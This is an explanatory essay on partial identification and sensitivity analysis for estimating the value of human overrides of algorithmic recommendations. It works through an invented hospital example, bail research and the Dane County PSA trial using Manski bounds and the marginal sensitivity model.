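# Bounding the value of human overrides when reviewers act on facts missing from the decision log

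## Why does the knowledge that makes an override useful also bias the estimate of its value?

Hospitals, courts and child-protection agencies use algorithms to recommend decisions, and many let a person make the final decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States where bail judges receive a report on each defendant with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they can reject. The reviewer is the person who makes the final decision, either after the algorithm or alongside it, and an override is a final decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. These organisations normally keep a decision log, which stores each case's recorded features, the recommendation, the final decision and, if known, the outcome.

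The override value is the number of bad outcomes that overrides prevented minus the number they caused, compared with following the algorithm in the same cases. The usual argument for letting people overrule an algorithm is that they notice things it cannot. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) describe this as a difference in data. The algorithm has a "longer" dataset, with many past cases, while the person often has a "wider" one, with more facts about the case at hand. Facts that the reviewer acted on but that don't appear in the log are unrecorded information. They may be what makes an override useful, but they also make the overridden cases different from the rest. Any estimate of the override value has to start from the log, so an analyst who compares the two groups is comparing cases that differ in ways the log doesn't show.

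When the gap keeps the data and stated assumptions from fixing a single value for a quantity, partial identification uses them to find the range in which it must lie. A range is less satisfying than a single estimate, so this section first shows how badly a reasonable-looking estimate can go wrong.

### An invented hospital log

An algorithm recommends discharge for 1,000 patients with identical records. Doctors agree in 800 cases and send those patients home, where 240 (30%) deteriorate. In the other 200 cases, doctors override the algorithm and keep the patients in hospital, where 40 (20%) deteriorate.

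The obvious calculation assumes that, if sent home, the 200 would have deteriorated at the same 30% rate as those who did go home. That would have meant 60 cases. Only 40 occurred, so the estimate is that the overrides prevented 20. Since all 1,000 records are the same, nothing in the log gives an analyst reason to doubt it.

But some of the patients were frail, which the doctors could see at the bedside but nobody recorded. At home, 70% of frail patients deteriorate, compared with 20% of robust ones. Of the 800 patients who went home, 160 were frail, so 112 frail and 128 robust patients deteriorated, which makes up the 240 in the log. Of the 200 whom the doctors kept, 120 were frail. At home, 84 of those and 16 of the 80 robust patients would have deteriorated, 100 in all. So the overrides prevented 60 cases, three times the estimate.

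The standard way to write this down uses potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the outcome that would follow a given decision, whether or not anybody took that decision. Each patient has two of them here: Y(home), which is 1 if the patient would deteriorate after going home and 0 otherwise, and Y(kept), the same for a patient who stays. The log can only ever contain one of the two for any patient. In this notation:

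- override value = 200 × (average Y(home) among kept patients − average Y(kept) among kept patients) = 200 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 60
- simple comparison = 200 × (average Y(home) among patients sent home − average Y(kept) among kept patients) = 200 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 20

All of the error is in the first average. The log establishes the 20%, but it has no Y(home) for any kept patient, so the analyst used the 30% from other patients instead.

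This bias is called confounding, and it arises when something missing from the data affects both the decision and the outcome. Frailty led the doctors to keep a patient and also raised the patient's risk at home. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, include the same structure in a general model of a person who decides with algorithmic advice. In that model, the person's private information is an unobserved confounder because both the decision and the potential outcomes depend on it.

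Unfortunately, the size of the error depends on how good the doctors are. To see this, we can fix the patients at 280 frail and 720 robust, have the doctors keep 200 of them, and vary only the doctors' ability to spot frailty.

| How the doctors choose the 200 | Frail patients among the 200 | Deteriorations at home that the 200 would have had | Simple estimate of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56 | 68 | 68 |
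| As in the example | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| Frail patients only | 200 | 140 | 50 |

As the doctors improve, the true value of their overrides rises and the estimate falls. Each frail patient they hold back makes the group that went home slightly healthier, and the analyst uses that group as the basis for comparison. A hospital that scored its doctors on the simple comparison would give them lower scores for looking carefully at their patients. The comparison is exactly right only in the top row, where the doctors' choices carry no information about risk.

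The error can also make the overrides look more useful than they were. Suppose a different thousand patients produce the same log: 800 went home and 240 of them deteriorated, while the doctors kept 200 and 40 of those deteriorated. The log doesn't record frailty, but 160 of the patients sent home were frail and all 200 kept in hospital were robust, perhaps because they were the ones with the energy to argue for another night. At home, 20% of those 200, or 40, would have deteriorated, the same number as in hospital. The overrides therefore prevented no deteriorations, but the simple comparison still gives 20 prevented. An analyst with only the log cannot tell this hospital from the first one, and can at best give a range that contains both answers.

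### When the outcome is missing altogether

The kept patients at least have some outcome. Bail data contain less information, because a defendant in jail cannot skip court. Data like these, in which the outcome is seen only after one of the possible decisions, are called selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses the bail case to explain that when a judge refuses release, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done outside.

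This gap is one-sided. When the algorithm recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, the data show any missed hearing or new arrest that detention would have prevented. When the algorithm recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, any misconduct the detention prevented is missing from the data. Ludwig and Mullainathan locate the missing data in this second group. A plain tally of known outcomes therefore includes the misconduct that overrides allowed but can never include the misconduct they prevented.

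To value the stricter overrides, an analyst has to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved from the outcomes of those who were released, which raises the same problem as in the hospital example. Angelova and colleagues compare a judge's misconduct rate among released defendants with the rate the algorithm would produce if it released the same share of people. Suppose an analyst estimates the algorithm's rate from the released defendants who scored below its cutoff. The estimated difference then equals the true difference plus a selection term, which is the misconduct rate that everyone below the cutoff would have if released, minus the rate among those below the cutoff whom judges did release. This term is zero only if, within that group, the judges' decisions are unrelated to the defendants' risk. If the judges identified and detained the riskier people, the term is positive,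 so the algorithm looks safer than it is and the judge looks worse than she is.

Missing outcomes and missing facts are separate problems that usually occur together. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes missing outcomes as a problem made worse by missing facts when a judge sees more than the features available to the algorithm. If judges saw only what is in the log, the outcomes of released defendants could stand in for those of detained defendants with the same recorded features, provided judges had released some defendants of every recorded type.

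### Facts in the log that the algorithm does not use

A reviewer can know something the algorithm didn't in two kinds of situation, which call for quite different treatment. In the milder one, the fact is in the log but the algorithm does not use it.

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova named this situation in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020). In runtime confounding, the historical data contain every fact that influenced both decisions and outcomes, but the model cannot use some of those facts when it predicts. Their main example is a child-abuse hotline. What a caller says influences whether the call worker investigates, and the agency records the call, but its software cannot process speech or text fast enough to inform a risk score while the worker decides. In other cases, law or ethics forbids using an input such as race. A university may also use grades and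 leave out what students tell their advisers because it wants a tool simple enough to interpret.

In such cases, people often drop the forbidden features from the training data as well. Coston and colleagues show that a model trained this way, only on cases where nobody acted, will underestimate the risk of inaction if staff acted on the riskier cases. In the hospital, the model would learn from the 800 discharged patients that the risk at home is 30%, when the risk for all 1,000 is 34%.

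If the log had a column for frailty, the analyst could correct the estimate in two stages. The first is to estimate risk from all the recorded facts, using the patients who went home. Of these, 112 of 160 frail patients deteriorated (70%), as did 128 of 640 robust ones (20%). The second is to apply those rates to all patients and average over frailty, which the algorithm may not use. With 28% of patients frail, this gives the correct 34%. Applied to the 120 frail and 80 robust patients whom the doctors kept, the same rates predict 100 deteriorations had they gone home. Subtracting the 40 that happened gives an override value of 60. The method that Coston and colleagues prefer also models the doctors' decision. Its error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so a good model of either the outcome or the decision can offset a weak model of the other.

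This works only if the recorded facts include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every type of case had some chance of receiving each decision. The hospital meets the second condition only because the doctors sent 160 frail patients home. If they had kept every frail patient, the log would have no frail patients sent home from which to estimate the 70%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that we should expect the second condition to fail when experts make the decisions, because experts who agree that a certain kind of case is dangerous will all decide it the same way.

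The first condition, that past decisions were unconfounded after adjusting for the recorded facts, matters most for overrides, but much work takes it for granted. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) criticizes several computer-science methods for selective labels because they assume it.

The term "private information" can mislead because Angelova and colleagues define it as whatever the judge has and the algorithm lacks, which includes some facts in the judge's file. The pretrial report shows the defendant's race and gender, a detailed description of the charges and the place of residence. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer has also noted an aggravating factor. The algorithm uses none of this, but an analyst with the file can adjust for it.

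### Facts in no record

Statistical adjustment cannot correct for a fact that was never recorded. Without the frailty column, the 1,000 records in the hospital log are the same again, so no statistical method applied to them can separate the frail patients from the robust ones.

Research on heart attacks provides a case close to the invented example. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict a patient's risk of heart attack and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions departed from it. They then had to ask whether those departures reflected mistakes or superior knowledge. A slide presentation titled *Diagnosing Physician Error* describes one way a doctor could be right to leave a high-risk patient untested, which is if the doctor knows the risk but expects little benefit from testing, for example in frail patients whom the researchers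 had not managed to exclude. A doctor at the bedside can readily see frailty, but it is hard to recover from billing codes and lab values.

In court, the unlogged facts are whatever a judge learns about the defendant's life. Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges in the city they studied about what they weigh when setting monetary bail. Judges who outperformed the algorithm put far more importance than the others on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The answers are self-reported, and Angelova and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Some of what judges learn could presumably be recorded. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention courtroom transcripts and video as possible ways to capture what the judge saw. Once an organisation records a fact, an estimate of the override's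 value can take it into account.

Extra information does not guarantee a better decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe two possibilities. The judge may read the additional facts correctly, in which case an algorithm that had them would reach the same decision. Or the judge may draw the wrong inference, in which case the algorithm would correctly reach a different decision even with the same facts. The second seems more common in the bail study. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. They also estimate that, if each judge's release rate is held fixed, overriding the algorithm added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate on average. The *Review of Economic Studies* version reports the same 90% and 10% shares.

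What makes this awkward for anyone with only a log is that the strong and weak judges overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike on paper. Angelova and colleagues could tell them apart because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which is outside evidence that most logs lack. (Whether data can reveal that reviewers hold extra information at all is a separate statistical question.)

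The simple comparison is biased when the reviewer's private signal helps predict risk, whereas a useless signal adds little bias. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that Louisiana judges give sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team loses unexpectedly. If a reviewer's overrides depended on football results, the overridden cases would be no riskier or safer than the rest, so the simple comparison would be fair.

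### Overrides that come from aims and incentives

Reviewers also override when they have no extra information. A judge may rank defendants by risk as the algorithm does and still want to detain more of them. Angelova and colleagues remove the effect of strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, where a judge who differs only in strictness has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. The override value still includes this effect, because detaining more people prevents some misconduct whoever they are. Similarly, keeping 200 patients in hospital will probably prevent some deterioration even if the doctors choose them by lottery. The value includes those prevented cases but not the cost of the jail cell or the bed.

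The reviewer may also care about something the outcome column does not measure. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. Sentencing is their clearest case, since judges consider remorse, culpability and society's view of a just punishment, while the algorithm predicts only reoffending. Rearrest counts would be a poor way to evaluate an override made out of mercy. Pretrial release is a cleaner test because the law largely limits the judge to considering the defendant's risk, which partly explains why so much of the evidence comes from bail.

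Incentives, including those the recommendation itself creates, also affect when reviewers override. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and Albright finds the pattern consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions. One plausible reason is that a release that goes badly is easier to defend when the algorithm recommended it. If so, the number of overrides in a log depends partly on how exposed to blame reviewers feel when they disagree, and overrides may fall after a policy change even if reviewers trust the algorithm's predictions no more than before.

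Whether such overrides bias the estimate depends on which cases they affect. A doctor who keeps patients whenever the ward has spare beds is choosing almost at random, so the simple comparison gives a fair estimate of her overrides' value. Another doctor keeps patients who have nobody at home because sending them off alone seems unkind, not because she expects them to get sicker. But if people who live alone deteriorate more often after discharge, and the log doesn't record who lives alone, the patients she sends home are healthier than the ones she keeps, and her overrides look less useful than they are.

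## What can the log show if nothing is assumed about the missing facts?

Two invented hospitals produced the same log, but their override values were 60 and 0. An analyst can find every other value the log allows with a method from the economist Charles Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains that the average outcome if everybody received a treatment has an observed part and a missing part. The method replaces the missing part with the lowest and the highest values it could take. This gives the no-assumption bounds, the range that remains when an analyst assumes nothing about the unobserved outcomes.

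### Only the overridden cases matter

Let U be the number of the 200 kept patients who would have deteriorated at home. Counting deteriorations gives:

- what happened: 240 (patients sent home) + 40 (patients kept) = 280
- following the algorithm: 240 (patients sent home) + U (patients kept)
- override value = (240 + U) − 280 = U − 40

The 240 cancels because the doctors and the algorithm made the same choice for those 800 patients. Only U is unknown, and it must be between 0 and 200, so the override value is between −40 and +160.

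The same steps work for any log that records an outcome after either decision. Suppose reviewers overrode the algorithm n times and b of those cases ended badly. The override value is U − b, where U is somewhere from 0 to n, so:

−b ≤ override value ≤ n − b

The range has a width of n, the number of overrides. Since b counts some of those n cases, it is between 0 and n, so the lower end is zero or negative, the upper end is zero or positive, and the range always includes zero. Even in the best possible log, where none of the 200 kept patients deteriorated, the range would run from 0 to 200. That would rule out net harm, but not the possibility that the overrides achieved nothing.

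Bounding the override value is still much easier than the problem Manski's bounds usually address, the effect of treating everybody compared with treating nobody. Sending all 1,000 patients home would have led to between 240 and 440 deteriorations, and keeping all of them to between 40 and 840. Keeping everybody could therefore have prevented up to 400 deteriorations or caused up to 600, a range 1,000 wide. Only 200 missing outcomes affect the override value, which is why methods that compare two policies directly, without first bounding each one, give narrower ranges.

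### Why more records do not help

Bounds are sharp when they are the narrowest that the data and the stated assumptions allow. Yasenov's test is whether every value between the ends is possible in some world that fits both. The hospital's range of 0 to 200 is sharp because, for any number in it, the same log could have come from a hospital where exactly that many of the kept patients would have deteriorated at home.

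A bigger log would not narrow the range per patient. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the range would be −400 to +1,600. Recorded features do not help either. If an analyst split the patients by age and bounded each group separately, the groups' lower ends would still add up to −40 and their upper ends to +160. Age helps predict a patient's risk only if the analyst assumes that kept patients resemble discharged patients of the same age, and unrecorded frailty makes that assumption doubtful.

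Clinicians would find both ends of the range implausible, but ruling them out takes knowledge from outside the log. For the value to be −40, all 200 patients would have had to be fine at home, so that the hospital stay caused all 40 deteriorations. For it to be +160, all 200 would have had to deteriorate at home, when only 30% of the discharged patients did. The textbook chapter *Bounds Estimation* gives Manski's reason for reporting the range anyway, which is that it is better than "precisely estimated nonsense". The log alone is also enough to reject some claims, such as that the doctors' overrides prevented 180 deteriorations.

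The "no-assumption" bounds still depend on three conditions. The outcome must have a lowest and a highest possible value, so the method gives no limits for something like an unlimited medical bill. The cases where doctors followed the recommendation cancel out only if the overrides did not affect other patients, for example by taking up beds those patients needed. The recommendation must also affect a patient's health only through the decision. These conditions are weaker than assuming that the doctors knew nothing extra, but an organisation should still check them.

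### When only releases reveal the outcome

Bail logs need a different count, because an override towards detention can prevent a recorded bad outcome but never cause one. A judge who rejected every recommendation to release could not do worse than the algorithm on override value alone, because the measure ignores the people she jailed who would have appeared in court if released.

One solution is to count mistakes. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judge each decision by what the person would do if released. Releasing someone who then offends or misses court is a false negative, and detaining someone who would have done neither is a false positive. When the reviewer and the algorithm agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases cancel as before, but in every override exactly one of them is right.

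| Override | What the defendant does, or would do, if released | Who was right | Can the log show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards release | Appears and does not offend | Reviewer | Yes |
| Towards release | Offends or misses court | Algorithm | Yes |
| Towards detention | Would offend or miss court | Reviewer | No |
| Towards detention | Would appear and not offend | Algorithm | No |

Suppose there are r overrides towards release, b of which end badly, and d overrides towards detention. The overrides towards release avoid r − b mistakes and add b, for a known net total of r − 2b. The overrides towards detention could all be right, which adds d to the total, or all be wrong, which subtracts d. So:

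r − 2b − d ≤ mistakes avoided, net ≤ r − 2b + d

The width is 2d. Divided by the total number of cases, it is twice the share of cases that the reviewer overrode towards detention. The factor of two arises because each unseen case can add anything from −1 to +1 to the total, whereas each unseen patient in the hospital example could change the total by only one.

The log therefore contains much more evidence about overrides towards release than about overrides towards detention. If a judge only overrides towards release, d is zero and the log gives her exact net score. If she only overrides towards detention, the range runs from −d to +d and the log contains no information about whether she was right. Unlike the hospital's range, this one can exclude zero, and it does so whenever the known total, r − 2b, is further from zero than d.

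### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, an arrested person first appears before a judge who chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The county tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, new crime and new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. Slides by Imai (2025), also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, list other information a judge may have, such as a police officer's affidavit about the arrest and a defence lawyer's account of the person's family and job.

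A computer calculated the PSA for every case, and the trial decided at random whether the judge would see it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse 1,891 first arrests. In the 948 cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the decisions were:

| | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 70 | 173 |

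The judge overrode the PSA in 232 cases, or about 24%, choosing release on signature in 162 and cash bail in 70. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it 284 times, or 30%, so seeing the recommendation brought some decisions into line with it.

#### What the randomisation identifies

The trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA recommendation, and the judge made the decision either way. It can therefore give a single value for how much showing the PSA changed the judge's rate of mistakes, but not for the rate itself.

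The log records false negatives, the people released on a signature bond who went on to offend. It cannot identify false positives, the people given cash bail who would not have offended on a signature bond. But everyone who would not offend on a signature bond was either released on one or given cash bail. Random assignment makes the combined share of these two groups the same, apart from chance, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. If the released group's share is one percentage point larger with the PSA, the cash bail group's share must be one point smaller. An analyst can therefore calculate the change in false positives from data on releases alone.

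Imai's slides give counts that illustrate the calculation for new crimes. Without the PSA, 211 of 943 people (22.4%) were released on signature and committed a new crime, compared with 202 of 948 (21.3%) with it. Another 494 people (52.4%) were released and did not commit one, compared with 503 (53.1%). So with the PSA, the false negative share was about 1.1 points lower and the false positive share about 0.7 points lower, a total fall in mistakes of less than two points. These calculations are approximate because the slides report higher outcome rates than the paper, 28% versus 25% for new crimes and 29% versus 18% for missed court dates. Ben-Michael and colleagues find no statistically significant effect of the PSA on the judge's mistakes. This fits the wider evidence reviewed in *Man and machine* (Dyevre 2026), in which such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing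 decisions.

The PSA's effect on a judge's accuracy does not show the value of the judge's overrides, because a judge who is equally accurate with and without the PSA might be much better than the PSA or much worse.

#### Bounding an algorithm that never decided alone

No group in the trial had the PSA make the decisions, but the computer recorded what the PSA recommended in every case, so an analyst can apply the count from the bail example. With r = 162 and d = 70, the net number of mistakes that the judge's overrides avoided lies between 92 − 2b and 232 − 2b. This range is 140 cases wide, or 14.8% of the 948 cases, twice the 7.4% that the judge overrode towards cash bail.

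Randomisation can narrow the bounds further. Among people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, the share who would offend if released is the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. In each half, that share is at least the share who were released and offended. Likewise, the share who would not offend if released is at least the share who were released and did not offend. For each of these minimums, the sharp bounds in Ben-Michael and colleagues use the higher of the two halves' values. This helps when the judge released people in one half whose counterparts in the other half got cash bail. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* describes Manski's bounds with an instrumental variable, which rest on the same idea and can be used when reviewers differ in leniency.

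The method works for any rule an analyst can run on the recorded cases, including one that no court has used. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, while the differences in false negatives were generally not significant.

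#### Which ranges exclude zero

The article published in September 2025 reports results for new crimes only. The 2024 preprint, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, covers all three outcomes. Both mainly compare the PSA with the decisions of a judge who did not see it, and comparisons with a judge who did see it gave similar results.

| Outcome if released | False positives | All mistakes, weighted equally | Judge preferred if one false positive costs at least |
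|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | PSA makes more | Zero not ruled out | 1.63 false negatives |
| New crime | PSA makes more | Zero not ruled out | 1.78 false negatives |
| New violent crime | PSA makes more | PSA makes more | 0.35 false negatives |

The preprint's introduction also claims that the PSA makes significantly more mistakes overall for missed court dates. This contradicts its threshold cost ratio of 1.63, which leaves the comparison ambiguous at equal costs. The PSA was not preferred for any outcome at any cost ratio from 0.01 to 100.

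The counts from the 948 cases explain the pattern. The judge released 162 people against the PSA's advice, and b of them went on to offend. The PSA would therefore have made 162 − b false positives that the judge avoided, while the judge made at most 70 that the PSA would have avoided. The PSA must do worse on false positives if b is below 92, that is, if fewer than 57% of the people released against its advice offended, which is an easy condition to meet.

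The judge made b false negatives that the PSA would have avoided, and avoided between 0 and 70 that the PSA would have made. The net gain from the overrides is therefore between −b and 70 − b. This range has the same form as the hospital's and includes zero unless more than 70 of the 162 offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues generally find no significant difference in false negatives.

For all mistakes together, the lower end of the range is 92 − 2b, so the overrides must have helped if fewer than 46 of the 162 offended. The result therefore depends mostly on how common the outcome is. Imai's slides report 44 new violent crimes among all 705 people whom the judge released on signature after seeing the PSA. Even if all 44 were among the 162 overrides, the lower end would be 4. New crimes of any kind were far more common, at 202 of the 705. If the 162 offended at that average rate, b would be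 about 46 and the lower end would be about zero. They probably offended more often, since the PSA had flagged them, which would make the lower end negative.

Suppose the cost ratio is ℓ, meaning that one false positive is as bad as ℓ false negatives. Each override towards release that turned out well then adds ℓ, each one that went badly subtracts 1, and in the worst case every override towards cash bail subtracts ℓ. The lower end becomes ℓ × (92 − b) − b, which is positive when ℓ is greater than b/(92 − b). With 46 bad outcomes, the overrides are sure to have helped once ℓ passes 1, and with 10, once it passes about 0.12. The thresholds in the table come from the other half of the trial and also allow for sampling error, but they are in the same order, with the one for violent crime far below the other two.

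These findings are provisional. According to *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the guide to the trial's data, they cover only half of the observations and half of the follow-up period and are meant to illustrate the method. The overall result for new crimes and missed court dates also does not extend to white arrestees or to women, for whom the preference between judge and PSA remains ambiguous.

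Counting mistakes has a deeper limit, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. They judge each decision only by what would happen on a signature bond, although the right decision may also depend on what would happen under cash bail. In Dane County people can pay their bail and leave, and Imai's slides show that 61 of the 243 people who got cash bail after the judge saw the PSA missed court anyway. Counting cash bail as the correct decision for these people gives the judge credit even though it did not prevent the missed hearing. Override value uses the outcomes that followed either decision, and the 948 cases alone give a range for it that is 232 cases wide and includes zero for all three outcomes.

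## How does the marginal sensitivity model narrow the range?

Neither end of the hospital's no-assumption range, −40 to +160, is believable. An analyst can rule out these extremes by assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded information influenced the doctors' decisions, then calculating the range that remains. The statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced a widely used version of this assumption, the marginal sensitivity model, in 2006.

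### A limit on the odds

The odds of an override are the number of overrides for each case in which the reviewer followed the algorithm. The doctors kept 200 patients and sent 800 home, so the odds were 1 to 4 for a patient about whom an analyst knows only the record. The doctors knew more, so the odds were higher for some patients and lower for others. The model's assumption is that unrecorded information multiplied or divided the odds by at most a factor Λ:

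1/Λ ≤ (odds of an override given the record and the unrecorded information) ÷ (odds given the record alone) ≤ Λ

The sensitivity parameter, Λ, is the largest factor by which unrecorded information could have multiplied or divided a patient's odds of being kept. When Λ is 1, that information made no difference to the decisions, so there was no confounding and the simple comparison is correct. The average chance of being kept is 20%, or odds of 1:4, so when Λ is 2, a patient's odds could have been anywhere from 1:8 to 1:2, a chance between 11% and 33%. When Λ is 3, the chance could have been between 8% and 43%.

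Dorn and Guo (2021) point out in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that an analyst does not have to describe the unrecorded information. It could be one fact or twenty, and it could affect decisions in any pattern within the limit set by Λ. The analyst does have to assume that, among patients alike in both the record and the unrecorded information, the doctors' choice was unrelated to how a patient would fare. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021) explain in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* that this assumption rules nothing out, because the unrecorded information can include the potential outcomes themselves. The restriction therefore comes entirely from Λ, which cannot be estimated from the log and has to be justified with other evidence.

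### From decisions to outcomes

Bounding the override value requires converting the model's limit on decisions into a limit on outcomes. Let p = 0.30 be the share of discharged patients who deteriorated, and let q be the unknown share of kept patients who would have deteriorated at home. The doctors kept 200q of the patients who would deteriorate at home and discharged 800p of them. These patients' odds of being kept were therefore 200q to 800p, which is q/p times the overall odds of 1 to 4. For patients who would be fine at home, the odds were (1 − q)/(1 − p) times the overall odds.

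The limit holds for frail patients and for robust ones, so it also holds for any mixture of the two, including the patients who would deteriorate at home. Both ratios must therefore lie between 1/Λ and Λ:

- 1/Λ ≤ q/p ≤ Λ
- 1/Λ ≤ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ≤ Λ

Solving each line for q and keeping the tighter limit at each end gives:

max(p/Λ, 1 − (1 − p)Λ) ≤ q ≤ min(pΛ, 1 − (1 − p)/Λ)

Dorn and colleagues derive the same limits for any yes/no outcome. The limits are sharp. Both equal the usual estimate when Λ is 1, and they approach Manski's no-assumption bounds as Λ grows.

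Both ratios matter. With Λ = 3, tripling the 30% rate would mean that 90% of the kept patients would have deteriorated at home and 10% would have been fine. But 70% of the discharged patients were fine, so the doctors would have had to cut the odds of keeping such patients by a factor of seven. The model allows at most a factor of three, which caps the deterioration rate for kept patients at 1 − 0.70/3, or about 77%.

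Multiplying q by the 200 overrides and subtracting the 40 deteriorations that happened gives the override value.

| Λ | Kept patients who would have deteriorated at home | Override value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +20 |
| 1.5 | 40 to 90 | 0 to +50 |
| 2 | 30 to 120 | −10 to +80 |
| 3 | 20 to 153 | −20 to +113 |
| No limit | 0 to 200 | −40 to +160 |

The ranges are lopsided because deterioration at home is the less common outcome. Doubling a 30% rate adds 30 percentage points, while halving it subtracts only 15.

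### The breakdown value

The lower end of the range is 60/Λ − 40, which reaches zero at Λ = 1.5. This is the breakdown value, the smallest sensitivity parameter at which the conclusion that the overrides helped no longer holds. If unrecorded information changed the odds by a factor smaller than 1.5, the overrides must have prevented more deteriorations than they caused. At 1.5 or above, the log is also consistent with overrides that had no net effect or did harm.

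An analyst can calculate the breakdown value without a table. If r is the rate of bad outcomes among the overridden cases and r is below p, the breakdown value is the larger of p/r and (1 − r)/(1 − p). In the hospital these are 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and 0.80/0.70 = 1.14, so the breakdown value is 1.5. If only 10 of the 200 kept patients had deteriorated, the breakdown value would have been 0.30/0.05 = 6, and the overrides would have helped by at least 10 cases even at Λ = 3. The no-assumption bounds could not have shown a benefit, because they always include zero.

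This kind of calculation predates the marginal sensitivity model. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got lung cancer more often. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) recounts the 1959 reply by Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors, who showed that the predisposition would have to be nine times more common among smokers than among non-smokers to explain the whole association. Few people thought that any gene had such a strong effect, so the calculation strengthened the case against smoking. The hospital's breakdown value of 1.5 is much less reassuring. It corresponds to unrecorded facts that raise a patient's chance of being kept from 20% to about 27%, and a bedside examination could plausibly change the decision by more than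 that.

### What frailty does to the odds

In the invented hospital, the true influence of the unrecorded information is known. The doctors kept 120 of the 280 frail patients, so the odds of being kept were 120 to 160, or 3 to 4, three times the overall odds. They kept 80 of the 720 robust patients, so the odds were 1 to 8, half the overall odds. An analyst who knew how much weight the doctors gave to frailty would have to set Λ to 3. The resulting range, −20 to +113, contains the true value of 60 but also zero, so even this analyst could not say whether the overrides helped.

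A smaller Λ would have been enough to include the truth. The doctors kept 100 of the 340 patients who would have deteriorated at home and discharged 240, so these patients' odds of being kept were 5/3 times the overall odds. At Λ = 5/3 the upper end of the range is exactly 60. The factor is smaller than three because some frail patients would have been fine at home and some robust ones would not, so a strong preference for keeping frail patients becomes a weaker preference for keeping those who would deteriorate. Zhao and colleagues define the model with the outcome itself in place of the unrecorded facts, and Dorn and Guo note that their bounds are the same under either definition. An analyst can learn something about frailty by asking doctors, but the 5/3 depends on the missing outcomes, so setting Λ from frailty is the cautious choice.

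Sometimes no finite Λ describes how the doctors decided. In the other hospital with the same log, where the overrides prevented nothing, the doctors kept none of the 160 frail patients. Those patients' odds of being kept were zero, and no finite Λ allows that. Yet the outcomes in that hospital fit the model at Λ = 1.5, and its override value of 0 is the lower end of the range at that Λ. Cui and Li (2025) point out in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* that a single Λ has to cover every case, so a few cases in which unrecorded facts almost completely determined the decision can push it so high that the range becomes useless for the rest. Their version of the model sets no limit on a chosen share of the cases.

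### The same limits in bail cases

The formula for q also works when the log shows outcomes only for people who were released. In the half of the Dane County trial where the judge saw the PSA's recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail 70 times when the PSA had recommended a signature bond. The best available guide to those 70 people is the 543 for whom the judge followed that recommendation. Suppose that the 543 committed new crimes at the average rate for everyone released, 202 out of 705, or about 29%. At Λ = 2, between 10 and 40 of the 70 would then have offended if released. On the net count of mistakes, these overrides are therefore worth between −50 and +10.

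Suppose also, as before, that 46 of the 162 people released against the PSA's advice offended. Those overrides avoided 116 mistakes and made 46, for a net gain of 70. The total is then between +20 and +80, compared with 0 to 140 with no assumption. This calculation is rough because 46 is probably too low. The no-assumption range is wider because it allows for the possibility that all 70 people given cash bail would have gone on to offend, even though fewer than a third of similar people did.

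### Records that differ

Real logs contain many types of case, and a hospital may override the algorithm more often for some than for others. The standard way to adjust for this is inverse-probability weighting. The analyst estimates the odds of an override for each case from its record, then gives each discharged patient a weight equal to those odds. If the doctors usually kept patients of a certain type, the few they sent home get large weights. The weighted group of discharged patients then resembles the kept group on everything in the log. Its weighted average outcome estimates how the kept patients would have fared at home, provided there was no confounding.

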